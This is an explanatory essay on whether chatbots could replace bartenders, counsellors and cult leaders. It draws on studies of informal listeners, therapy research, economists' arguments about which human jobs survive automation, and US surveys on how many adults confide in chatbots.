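# Could chatbots replace bartenders, counsellors and cult leaders?

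## What bartenders, counsellors and cult leaders do, and what replacing them would mean

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Most current ones run on large language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of text to write fluent replies. People use them to draft emails and fix code. Many also use them to talk through a bad day, work on anxiety or depression, have some company, or ask what God wants from them. These more personal uses overlap with what people have long done for one another, sometimes for money.

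Bartenders hear about customers' troubles as a sideline to selling drinks. Counsellors do it for a fee, with training and under professional rules. Cult leaders offer an explanation of everything and a group to belong to, and usually demand a lot in return. Each role combines several jobs, and a chatbot may be able to do one but not another, so it helps to consider the jobs separately before asking whether a machine could fill the role.

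### Behind the bar

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, bartenders greet customers, take orders, pour and mix drinks, check that customers are old enough to drink, clean the bar and take the money. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search*, part of the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, also lists keeping order. Bartenders ask loud and obnoxious customers to leave, or physically remove them, and try to persuade people who have drunk too much to stop or take a taxi.

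For *Infrahealth politics*, Boirot, Cazorla and colleagues (2025) observed 33 bars in Marseille between March and October 2023 and interviewed 38 bartenders. The bartenders calmed quarrels and slowed down customers' drinking, sometimes against the bar's financial interest. They occasionally helped a regular find work or somewhere to stay.

A bartender also hosts a place. Someone who comes in to talk to the bartender ends up sitting next to other people, and may come back to see them. So the job has at least four parts (serving, keeping order, hosting and listening), and chatbots compete directly only with listening. That is the part people have in mind when they compare a chatbot to a bartender, and it has the least research behind it.

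### What customers tell people who are not therapists

The most detailed description of this sort of listening comes from *Hairdressers As Caregivers* (Cowen, Gesten and colleagues, 1979), which reports interviews of about an hour each with 90 hairdressers in Rochester, New York. The interviewers carefully separated ordinary chat that touched on personal matters from cases where a client was moderately to seriously upset and wanted to unburden herself or get advice. The hairdressers estimated that upset clients took up a third of their talking time. On average, they saw 55 customers a week and talked with each for 25 minutes, which implies more than seven hours a week talking with upset clients.

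Children came up most, followed by physical health, marriage, depression and anxiety. Sex came up less often, and drugs and alcohol hardly at all. Customers discussed more than half of the serious problems over several appointments, which makes sense given that over 80% of the customers came at least once a month.

The hairdressers also rated, from 1 to 5, how often they responded in various ways. They most often offered support and sympathy (3.98), tried to be lighthearted (3.90) or just listened (3.73). They less often told the client to count her blessings (3.28), gave advice (2.97), asked questions to draw her out (2.72) or tried to get her to talk to someone else (2.62). A trained counsellor would rely much more on questions, and would refer elsewhere anyone who needed a different kind of care.

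About half of the hairdressers enjoyed hearing these problems and six disliked it, but 81 of the 90 could recall an incident that was serious or left them perplexed. In one incident, a customer undressed in front of a full salon during a psychotic episode.

Only 53% of the hairdressers approached gave an interview, and Cowen and colleagues thought their sample leaned towards people who like helping. A bigger limitation is that nobody asked the clients. The hairdressers rated their own effectiveness at 4.01 out of 5 and the interviewers rated it at 3.57, but neither rating measures whether clients felt better later, which Cowen and colleagues acknowledged they did not know. A sequel by Cowen, Gesten and Davidson, also called *Hairdressers as Caregivers*, reported that women in the trade were more help-oriented than men and came across as more effective helpers, but these findings also concern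 impressions of the helper.

In the 1979 interviews, a hairdresser said that a competitor down the street was superb with hair but close to going out of business because he couldn't listen to people. She called herself a B-minus hairdresser and said her own business was booming. She wasn't a neutral witness, but if she was right, customers were paying for listening as part of the price of a haircut, and earnings statistics wouldn't show it separately.

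The record for bartenders is patchier. Cowen and colleagues describe a 1970s project that trained bartenders to refer troubled patrons to mental health services. In a survey before the training, about 80% of the bartenders said they felt some responsibility for patrons with personal problems, and 58% could describe something they had done, such as phoning a patron's friends. The student newspaper feature *last call confessions* (The Oak Leaf, 2025) describes bartenders who still come to work expecting to hear about the lives of strangers and regulars.

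The fullest figures come from Japan. Ohnishi, Nakao and colleagues (2012), in *Utilization of bar and izakaya-pub establishments among middle-aged and elderly Japanese men*, sent a questionnaire to all 260 registered bars and pubs in one part of Nagasaki prefecture and got 103 replies. Of the owners and managers who replied, 68% had talked with customers about personal or private matters. Work was the most common subject, at 56%, and about a third had heard about debts. But only 16.5% had ever had a conversation they considered serious, which is far less than the hairdressers' third of all talking time. Some of the gap must come from the wording of the questions and from who chose to answer, but some may be real, since a hair appointment puts two people together for 45 minutes with little else to do.

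Ohnishi and colleagues also mention their own unpublished survey of 816 men aged 40 and over in the prefecture, 9% of whom said they had discussed private problems with the owner or manager of a bar or pub. The two figures are compatible. Each bartender serves many people, so most bartenders can hear about private problems even if most drinkers never discuss theirs. The 9% is more useful for the question of replacement, because it is closer to the size of the demand.

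Ohnishi and colleagues suggest that middle-aged Japanese men confide in bar owners because they fear losing face at home and damaging their prospects at work, and a bar owner has no stake in either. A chatbot has no stake either and has no other customers to gossip with, although the company that runs it may keep a record of the conversation. Cowen and colleagues suspected that people approach bartenders around a crisis and with their inhibitions lowered, whereas a hairdresser's clients have built up trust over years. If so, some of what bartenders hear depends on alcohol, which a chatbot doesn't supply.

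Some of the benefit may have little to do with talking to staff. The psychiatrist Matthew Dumont spent much time in a skid row bar in the 1960s and concluded, as Cowen and colleagues report, that such places helped to sustain life for some homeless men. The bar gave those men a room and familiar company as well as a bartender. Dumont wanted health workers to use taverns as outposts.

Others besides Dumont wanted to put bartenders to use. *Bartenders*, Chun's article for the drinks trade, describes a 1977 proposal to train them as "gatekeepers" who recognise signs of mental illness and tell customers where to get help. The proposal did not lead directly to an established programme for bartenders. Sceptics questioned whether someone selling drinks could give unbiased counsel, and a psychologist whom Chun quotes said that telling one disorder from another takes long training. Barbers interviewed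 for a British study, *Barbershops as a setting for supporting men's mental health*, could see themselves passing on leaflets and phone numbers, but were uneasy about overstepping their role without training. This evidence suggests that people in these trades will listen and often point someone towards help, but do not think of themselves as treating anyone.

### The counsellor

Counsellors provide treatment, but most people in trouble never see one. A 1960 national survey of Americans, cited by Cowen and colleagues, found that among those who sought help for an emotional problem, 42% went to clergy, 29% to physicians and 18% to mental health professionals. *We almost had the whole block's phone number on the wall* (Hagler, Hamby and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in the life stories of 170 people in southern Appalachia. About 68% mentioned at least one informal helper, and 9%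 mentioned professional help. The region is poor, rural and short of professionals, and the interviewers asked about people's lives in general, so 9% is probably a low estimate for the whole country.

The first thing a professional adds is a technique. In cognitive behavioural therapy, for example, clients learn to notice a recurring thought ("everyone at work despises me"), test it against the evidence, and gradually do the things they have been too afraid to do. Much of this can go into a workbook, which is one reason programmers took up this therapy early.

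In 1979 the psychologist Edward Bordin proposed that a working relationship in therapy consists of a bond between client and therapist, agreement on goals, and agreement on the tasks for reaching them. Researchers call this the therapeutic alliance and measure it by questionnaire, typically by asking clients how far they agree with statements about trust, goals and tasks. Clients who report a stronger alliance tend to improve somewhat more, though this may be partly because clients who are already getting better think well of their therapist. When the client fills in the questionnaire, it records only the client's side, so people can rate their alliance with a chatbot as readily as with a human. A high score would show that the user felt a bond and agreed with the plan, but not whether the chatbot is someone with whom a person can have a bond.

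Counsellors also handle crises. When a client talks about suicide, the counsellor has to judge how immediate the danger is, make a plan, and sometimes call a relative or an ambulance. Counsellors are legally responsible for their work, and one who betrays a confidence or ignores an obvious danger can lose their licence or be sued. A chatbot cannot hold a licence or an insurance policy, and if it does harm, either a company is responsible or nobody is.

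Friends do some of this and more. *A comparison of formal and informal help*, a study of people recovering from depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, found active listening and a non-judgemental attitude in both kinds of relationship. Practitioners were more restrained and targeted, while family and friends were spontaneous and offered fun, shared activities and a two-way relationship. A bartender is somewhere in between, because he is paid but can talk to customers about his own life. A chatbot fits neither kind of help well, because it can be as chatty as a friend at any hour but never needs help in return. Hagler and colleagues regard that kind of give and take as part of how informal help works, because people who have received help feel obliged to give some later.

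### The cult leader

"Cult" is a loaded word, and many scholars of religion prefer "new religious movement". In ordinary use, "cult" means a group whose leader claims special standing, as a prophet, a healer, or the only person who understands what is coming. The German sociologist Max Weber called this kind of leader's power charismatic authority. It rests on followers' belief in the leader's exceptional personal qualities, whereas a king's authority rests on custom and a tax inspector's on rules.

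Whether followers recognised a leader's gift mattered more to Weber than whether the leader really had it. Followers could also withdraw that recognition, and a prophet risks losing it when the signs stop coming or followers see no good come of following. If charisma lies in what followers believe, a chatbot could have it without any special gift, as long as people believed it had one.

A chatbot could take over a cult leader's teaching more easily than the work of binding followers to one another. Teaching a doctrine is mostly a matter of words, and a language model can write scripture and adapt it to each reader. But cult members also eat and work together, watch one another and often marry one another, so leaving the leader means leaving the other members too. A private conversation with a chatbot creates none of those ties unless users seek each other out.

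Cult leaders also ask for savings, labour, celibacy and a break with the family. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1992 that such demands drive away half-hearted members, which leaves the rest with a more committed group, and that those who stay also contribute more themselves. Most chatbots cost at most a monthly subscription, and a user can leave by closing the window. A user may still give up a great deal because of what a chatbot has written, but no leader collects the savings and no fellow members have made the same sacrifice.

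### Companions, therapists and assistants

"Chatbot" covers products with different purposes. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, exist mainly for company, friendship or romance. They usually have a name and a personality, and keep some record of earlier conversations. Therapy chatbots aim to treat or ease psychological distress. Woebot, one of the best known, relied largely on replies its makers had written in advance, while newer ones generate their own. General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are for any task, and people also use them for emotional support.

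The labels describe what the maker intended, but users take little notice of them. Someone can spend months confiding in an assistant built for office work. This makes evidence about one kind of chatbot hard to apply to another. A trial of a therapy chatbot with fixed replies reveals little about what a general assistant, which composes its own, will write to a user who believes he has received a revelation. Incentives also differ, because a course of therapy is supposed to end, while a company that sells companionship by the month earns more when users stay.

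### Effects, choices and jobs

People who ask whether chatbots could "replace" someone tend to treat three questions as one. Can a chatbot produce the effect, such as relief from depression or the feeling of being heard? Will people choose it, given that some will pay extra for a human? And will there be less paid work for humans as a result?

A chatbot could be as effective as a therapist and still increase the demand for therapists. Suppose a company releases one that treats mild depression exactly as well as a therapist does. In a town where 1,000 people are seeking help, 180 see a mental health professional, which was the American proportion in 1960. The other figures here are invented. Thirty of the 180 leave their therapists for the chatbot, and another 400 people, who would otherwise have gone to a priest or a family doctor, try it too. If one in ten of those 400 decides after a few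 weeks to see a therapist, therapists gain 40 clients and lose 30, a net gain of 10. If only one in twenty does, they have a net loss of 10.

Economists call one service a substitute for another if using it reduces demand for the other, and a complement if using it raises that demand. The chatbot in the example is a substitute for the 30 and a complement for the 40. Only a count of what people do can show which effect is larger, and a trial of the chatbot's effect on depression would not include that count.

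Conversely, a machine can fail the test of effect and still take work from people, if it is free and the human charges $150 an hour. Bars could also lose sales when people spend the evening at home talking to a companion chatbot, even if the chatbot isn't doing a bartender's job. Researchers call it social displacement when time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Most of the people displaced this way are friends and relatives, who weren't being paid.

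The usual question about jobs barely makes sense for cult leaders, because no agency counts them and few people outside a cult would mind if there were fewer. The nearest equivalent is whether people would give a chatbot the devotion, money and time they would have given a human leader, or whether chatbots would attract people who would never have joined any group.

### How trials measure an effect

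To test whether a chatbot relieves distress, researchers can run a trial with a waitlist control, in which they randomly assign volunteers either to start using the chatbot now or to wait until the study ends. People often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway, so the waiting group shows how much improvement would have happened without the chatbot. The comparison is lenient because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and some may put off other steps while they wait for help. A chatbot that does better than a waiting list has done better than nothing over a couple of months, but the trial doesn't show that it would do better than a counsellor.

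Effect size, written d, expresses the gap between two groups in a common unit by dividing the difference between their averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose the chatbot users finish with an average of 9 points on a depression questionnaire, the waiting group finishes with 12, and the standard deviation is 6. Then d = (12 − 9)/6 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average chatbot user ends up better off than about 69% of the people still waiting. Because d depends on the comparison group, 0.5 against a waiting list is a very different result from 0.5 against another treatment.

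To find out whether a chatbot is about as good as a therapist, researchers need a non-inferiority trial. Before it starts, they set a margin, which is the largest shortfall they would accept, say 2 points on the questionnaire. They then estimate the actual shortfall and its range of uncertainty. If the whole range lies below 2 points, the chatbot is non-inferior, which means it may be slightly worse, but by less than the margin. If the range runs from 1 point better to 4 points worse, the result is inconclusive. Small studies often produce results like this, and headlines reporting "no significant difference" can make them look like ties.

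## Economic arguments about which human roles survive capable machines

Several economists start from the assumption that machines can do every task at least as well as people, and ask what anyone would still pay a person to do. This assumption rules out the usual defence of bartenders and counsellors, that no machine could be good enough, so any work left to people must survive for some other reason.

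### Comparative advantage, preference and morality

The economist Daniel Susskind has proposed three such reasons, which he calls limits to automation.

One argument rests on comparative advantage. Susskind illustrates it with the footballer Lionel Messi. Even if Messi were secretly the world's fastest knitter, he should still play football, because an hour of knitting would cost him far more in lost earnings than it would cost a slower knitter. Likewise, some tasks could still go to people even if machines were better at everything, as long as machine time is scarce and has better uses. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or hold 10 conversations, while a person can manage one of either. The machine gives up ten contracts for each conversation it holds and the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for the machine to draft and the person to talk. But this doesn't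 determine what the person earns, and in some of Susskind's own models people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks and their wages fall to zero.

Another limit is that people may prefer a human to do something even when the result is no better. Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players for decades, but people still pay to watch humans play. For counselling, the relevant preference is for empathy. Susskind distinguishes understanding what someone feels from feeling it with them. He thinks machines have become very good at understanding but have made no progress on feeling, because that would require a conscious machine. A dying person who wants someone to share in their suffering may get nothing from a machine's excellent reply. Susskind suggests the same might be true of a priest's parishioners and a psychologist's patients.

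He also thinks professionals often confuse the way they have always done a job with what the customer wants. Plenty of people who used to take their taxes to a friendly accountant just wanted the return filed. Some counselling clients probably also just want a result, such as someone who wants to be rid of a phobia of dogs and may not care how. But someone whose child has died doesn't have a problem that a technique can remove, and may care a great deal about who is listening.

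The last limit is moral. People may believe that a human ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal, however well a machine would make them. In counselling, this might apply to breaking a client's confidence or having someone taken to hospital against their will. These decisions are very important but take up little of a counsellor's time, so on their own they wouldn't support many jobs.

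Susskind doesn't regard any of these limits as solid. If machines became much better than doctors at diagnosis, few people would still insist on a human, and tastes could even shift towards things made by machines. The moral limit holds only for people who would keep a human in charge regardless of the results.

### Cheap goods and costly company

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* that a lasting taste for human service will support many jobs, though it may not. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on the human who provides them. His examples include hospitality workers and therapists, which covers bartenders and counsellors, as well as clergy and spiritual guides, whose roles are more respectable versions of the cult leader's.

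A job can belong to the relational sector even if machines do most of it. In June 2026, Imas gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the example of a doctor. Machines might take over the insurance forms and the calls to drug companies. If patients would still pay more to have a person deliver the diagnosis and support them, Imas would call the job relational.

His argument begins with automation making ordinary goods cheaper. A household with the same pay can then buy more, which economists call a rise in real income. How it spends the gain depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for something rises when income rises by 1%. If food has an elasticity of 0.3, a household that becomes 10% richer buys about 3% more food, and food becomes a smaller share of its budget. If restaurant meals have an elasticity of 1.5, the household buys 15% more of them and their share grows. Something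 like this happened to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, although Americans eat at least as much.

Baumol's cost disease adds to the shift. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did 200 years ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with what they could earn in industries where each worker produces more every year. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. Counselling is similar, since an hour of it still takes a counsellor an hour. If people keep buying such services as prices rise, a growing share of all spending goes to them. Imas regards this as good news in an automated economy because the higher prices become workers' wages.

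His argument rests mainly on income. He reports that Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimate that income effects account for over 75% of the historical movement between sectors, and price effects for about a quarter. Their 2021 paper, *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, fits a model to postwar data from 39 countries and household data from the United States and India, and describes income effects as explaining "the bulk" of the change within countries. But the paper covers the movement from agriculture to manufacturing to services, and services include banking and software as well as bars. The result shows that people buy more services as they get richer, but not that they are paying for those services to be provided by a human.

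The household figures have the same weakness. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and Imas writes that the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. He also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce. That labour includes both waiters whom customers enjoy talking to and dishwashers whom they never see and wouldn't miss.

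Imas has a theory of why demand for human service should keep growing once people have enough of everything else. Following the French thinker René Girard, he argues that people want things partly because others want them and can't have them, and that this desire is never satisfied for long. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that randomly chosen others wouldn't be able to get it. An experiment with art prints, described in a later section, suggests that AI involvement weakens this appeal.

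This argument explains demand for hand-stitched suits better than demand for counselling. Clients don't usually show off their therapists or enjoy knowing that other people are on the waiting list. The argument may fit a bar where the staff greet a few regulars by name, and it fits a cult rather well, since a place in the leader's inner circle is valuable largely because most members don't have one. For counselling, Imas has to rely on a simpler preference for human company and empathy, which he told Patel he also believes exists.

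He acknowledges that no one has measured much of this. To find out which jobs are relational, he said, researchers would have to ask people what they would pay for the same service with a human doing a particular task and with a machine doing it. He declined to make a prediction without those answers. According to his essay, education, care, hospitality, therapy and local services together employ nearly 50 million Americans, but that number includes everyone who works in them, whether or not customers care who they are.

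### Pianists, waiters and horses

Adam Ozimek, chief economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, looks for evidence in jobs that machines could have taken long ago. In the group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, published in February 2026, he begins with the player piano of 1895, which needed no pianist. Hotels and bars still hire pianists. The United States has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850, even though anyone can hear the best recordings for almost nothing.

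Ozimek's other main example is waiters. Tablets that let diners order and pay at the table reached 125 branches of the restaurant chain Chili's in 2013, and thousands of restaurants now use them. There are still 1.9 million waiters, slightly below the peak, and expensive restaurants are the least likely to use the tablets. Ozimek concludes that the human touch seems to be a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it when their incomes rise, though he admits that evidence is hard to find.

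One reader objected, in the comments EIG published below the essay, that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times. The country now has about half as many musicians per person, despite being many times richer. Another reader defended Ozimek, arguing that live music has always been a normal good, since richer people buy more of it at any given moment, but that recordings arrived in the meantime. The same reader compared live music to horses, which were a normal good in 1880 and still are, although there are far fewer of them now.

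The defence leaves musicians with little of the protection they would want from it. A service needs an income elasticity above zero to be a normal good, and above 1 to take a growing share of spending, as Imas predicts. But a service can meet either condition and still lose its customers if somebody invents a good enough substitute. Ozimek more or less accepts this. He mentions the musicians who accompanied silent films, and says that lower costs or higher quality can outweigh the value people put on the human touch. He would respond to lost work with wage subsidies, which can only help if some demand for human workers remains.

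The waiters are also weaker evidence than they look. Ozimek writes that their job has been fully automated on paper, but tablets have taken over only ordering and paying. Waiters still carry plates and notice when a child has spilled a drink. This makes them a good comparison for bartenders, who would keep pouring, hosting and breaking up quarrels if customers took their troubles to a chatbot instead. A bar might still need as many staff, unless customers had been coming for the listening.

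### New things to buy

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, raises an objection similar to the example of horses. He discusses the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of machines, land and companies. It has long been around 60%. Trammell expects it to fall towards zero, but he first makes the best case he can for the opposite view.

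Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they have and L is the amount of human service. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, while human service can provide at most 1, so this person has only a mild taste for human service. An extra unit of machine-made goods is worth 10e^(−K) to them, and an extra unit of human service is worth e^(−L). In a competitive market, prices follow those values.

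If human service stays at one unit per person, because the number of people doesn't grow, while machines multiply, its share of spending rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and nearly 99% when K is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that more of them are almost worthless, so they spend their money on human service, which is still scarce. Even a small preference for humans is then enough for workers to receive nearly all income.

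Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because K won't just be more of the same goods. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, when people there produced horses, cheese and yurts. These economists could have predicted that everyone would eventually have enough of those goods and spend the rest of their money on singers. But singers' share of spending is still close to zero today, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. In the formula, the 10 keeps rising. Coca-Cola's history is similar on a smaller scale. Nobody else can make Coke, and Americans drink far more soda than they used to. Yet the original drink's share of soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, as rivals kept introducing new drinks.

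In a comment below Imas's essay, Trammell applied this to the evidence about rich households. Comparing rich and poor people today shows how spending on existing goods changes with income, but not how people will spend when new kinds of goods are available. A medieval Englishman with 40 times the average income, Trammell wrote, would be a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money now. Hubmer's research partly supports both men. Richer households do favour labour-intensive goods, but the American labour share has fallen anyway, which Hubmer attributes to new technology that made capital more useful. Imas told Patel that some economists think changes in accounting explain the fall.

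Imas and Trammell disagree less about jobs than it may seem. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, but he is asking which sectors spending and employment will move to. Trammell accepts that wages may rise even while their share of income shrinks. A forecast about shares is therefore not enough to predict whether a particular trade will have customers. For example, if counselling's share of the economy halved while the economy tripled, spending on counsellors would still rise by half.

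Another of Trammell's arguments has more direct consequences for a bartender, because it concerns time. Let L now be the fraction of a person's time that they spend on human service, and let N stand for the quality of what machines offer. Satisfaction becomes

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L.

Once N(1 − e^(−K)) is greater than 1, every hour with the human makes the person worse off, even if it is free. Most people would turn down a free ticket to a mediocre film for the same reason. A visit to the bar takes up an evening, so better entertainment at home could draw customers away, and subsidising the drinks might not bring them back. Counselling is less exposed because clients usually go in the hope of feeling better the rest of the time, rather than to enjoy the hour itself.

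In Forethought's essay, Trammell also briefly lists religious evangelism, alongside lawsuits and weapons, among the goods that people value because they help them beat their rivals. If one movement recruits with a thousand chatbots, its competitors have a reason to deploy two thousand. Such spending can hold its value however cheap each conversation becomes, but none of it needs to go to human preachers.

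### Work that isn't worth automating

A job could also stay human because machines are more useful elsewhere. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence, defined as knowing how to do all valuable work with computing power. Some of this work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its price soars. Energy, food and scientific research are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning that growth can continue without more of it. Restrepo's examples include hospitality, crafts and customer support.

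In his model, machines eventually do all of the bottleneck work, though people may do some alongside them. This contradicts a common reading of comparative advantage, in which machines and people would each specialise. If only people did some essential task, that task would stand still while everything else expanded, and it would hold back the whole economy. There is no such pressure to automate supplementary work, so society may prefer to use its compute for fusion power or asteroid defence and leave bartending to people.

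An hourly wage can't stay above the value, in other uses, of the compute needed to do the same work, because above that point the machine is cheaper. If replacing a bartender for an hour took 20 units of compute, each worth $2 in other uses, no bartender could earn more than $40 an hour for long. Restrepo shows that total wages would still be at least as high as before, provided that labour and compute are the only scarce resources, since people could still produce things in the old way. But compute keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't, so labour's share of income goes to zero.

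This is fairly reassuring for the physical side of bartending. A machine that mixes drinks, mops the floor and removes drunk customers needs hardware and energy as well as computation, and Restrepo includes all of these in the cost. It is much less reassuring for conversation, because chatbots already hold long conversations for free or for a small monthly fee, so α is tiny for listening. If clients saw no difference between a counsellor and a chatbot, the counsellor would be competing with the price of a subscription.

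Pay for counselling by text could also fall suddenly. In Restrepo's model, automation arrives gradually and wages change smoothly when compute is scarce. But when compute is plentiful and only the know-how is missing, which looks more like the situation in text counselling, a worker's pay can drop on the day the last task becomes automatable.

Restrepo considers whether a therapist's human touch might be impossible to replace. He imagines a system that performs as well as the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on seeing a person. He thinks that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch, so he treats that touch as an extra cost of automation. Susskind's point about empathy is that for some people nothing makes up for its absence. Restrepo's other example, a sick child whose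 parents could refuse a superior machine doctor, is persuasive because everybody involved wants the child to recover, but it is less useful for understanding the bereaved client, who isn't waiting for a cure.

Imas told Patel that he often hears predictions that people will get used to AI therapists and come to see them as the better product. He countered that people who prefer dealing with other people are more likely to find a partner and have children, so evolution should preserve or even strengthen that preference. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in future. Even if Imas is right, natural selection would take generations to have this effect, which is too slow to help anyone now training as a counsellor.

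### How big the human premium has to be

The human premium is the extra amount someone will pay, or the quality they will give up, to be served by a person. A customer chooses the person when this premium is larger than the difference in price plus any advantage the machine has in quality. If a counsellor costs $150 a session, a chatbot costs almost nothing, and the two are equally helpful, a client will choose the counsellor only if their premium is at least about $150. If an insurer pays all but $20, the premium only has to be about $20, so insurers' decisions could matter as much as clients' feelings. Bartenders are in a better position because customers who come for a drink get the listening free.

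Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI safety, has compiled a list of jobs that might be safe from machines that do everything well and cost less than a tenth of what a person needs to live on. The list includes:

- performers and athletes whom people pay to watch
- doctors, priests, nannies and others whom people trust more because they are human, or whom the law requires to be human
- people who give AI systems feedback about what humans want
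- skilled partners in activities that people want to share with other people, such as improvised comedy or sex
- servants and craftspeople whose main value is as a status symbol
- surrogate mothers, and donors of blood or organs.

Counsellors would belong with the doctors and priests, a group Dearnaley is doubtful about. Many people have told him that they would never let a machine do such work for their families. He believes they mean it, but he isn't sure the feeling will last once the machine's work is demonstrably as good and far cheaper. He suspects that demand for humans will then fall, perhaps quite rapidly, and he considers priests the most likely exception. Trammell told Patel that he expects legal protection through licensing rules to be transitional.

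Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the premium with real money in *Creative destruction*. People designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others on its own. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play each game instead of a basic version. Over three studies with 1,025 participants, the AI's games did better than those of both amateurs and creative professionals. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones.

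The researchers told some buyers whether a person or an AI had designed each game. If buyers valued human work for its own sake, this should have shrunk the AI's lead. The lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who hadn't been told and 6.0 cents among those who had, a difference well within chance. The buyers who were told had noticed the information, since they recalled it correctly for 93% of games. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

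That result counts against the assumption that a "made by humans" label will sell things, but it leaves room for a modest premium. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, which is a lot for a game worth about 40 cents. The human designers had also used AI to write their code, so buyers weren't choosing between handmade and machine-made games. And buyers spent about a minute playing a game made by a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between maker and customer might bring out a preference that a label doesn't. Counselling can provide that familiarity, since a client may see the same counsellor every week for a year.

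The premium for human service can also be negative. *Human or Robot?* (2025), a study of delivery services, cites an experiment by Holthöwer and Van Doorn in which people preferred a robot to a human when buying something embarrassing, such as medicine for a sexually transmitted disease, because they felt less judged. Much of what people tell counsellors and bartenders is also embarrassing. The Japanese men who confided in bar owners to avoid losing face at home might have paid extra to confide in a machine instead.

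People with the same tastes can also make different choices because their incomes differ. One reader of the EIG essay expected poor people to get robot nurses and doctors while the well-off kept human ones. A rich client and a poor one could value a human counsellor equally compared with everything else they want, but only the rich one would pay $150 for one.

### A counsellor's caseload

All of these arguments concern whole economies or deliberately simple choices between a human and a machine. As in the earlier example of the town, a counsellor's practice also depends on how many new users the chatbot refers to counsellors. Suppose 20 of 100 people in distress see a counsellor. A cheap chatbot then draws away 8 of the 20 but also reaches 50 people who had no help before. If it refers 5 of those 50 to counsellors and they go, counsellors end up with 20 − 8 + 5 = 17 clients. If it refers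 10, they end up with 22. They break even at 8 referrals, or 16% of the new users.

The human premium affects the first number because the clients who care most about having a person are the ones who stay. The second depends more on how the company designs the chatbot and whether counsellors have room for new clients.

Counting clients can also be misleading. Suppose the 8 who left had mild problems and came every two weeks, while the 5 new clients have worse problems and come weekly. Counsellors lose four sessions a week and gain five, so they are slightly busier with three fewer clients, and the work is harder. With a better chatbot, counsellors would probably lose more clients and gain fewer, since fewer of its users would need anyone else.

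## Surveys and chat logs on who confides in chatbots

How much chatbots change counsellors' caseloads depends on how many people use them and how many of those people would otherwise have gone to a counsellor. Researchers now have a reasonable estimate of the first number, at least for the United States. The second is much harder to estimate because it depends on what people would have done without chatbots.

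### How many people do it

The best estimate is that about one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of adults used chatbots. Of those users, 20% said they ever did so for emotional support or advice and 8% for companionship, or 10% and 4% of all adults. Among adults under 30, one in five used chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

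Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, so enthusiasts can't sign themselves up. But the response rate is about 3% once refusals and dropouts at every stage are included, and weighting can only partly correct for the missing people.

At almost the same time, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked a broader question and found that 16% of adults had sought information or advice about their mental health from AI in the past year. This would include reading up on the symptoms of bipolar disorder. Only 9% of adults had talked through their own concerns with AI as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's 10%.

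Other surveys give far higher figures. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) asked adults under 50 on how many days in a typical week they used AI to discuss or deal with mental health concerns, and 35% said at least one. Age can't explain much of the gap, since only a fifth of the under-30s in Pew's survey had ever used chatbots for emotional support. But these respondents came from a commercial panel that people join to take surveys online, and they are probably more comfortable with software than most people. The survey also asked how often people did this without first asking whether they did it at all, which may have led some to answer "one day".

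The highest American figure, 54%, is from a survey for George Mason University reported in OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. British estimates are just as far apart. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites 8% of adults using AI for "emotional purposes" each week. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites 37% who have turned to chatbots for mental health support. A review mentioned in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users.

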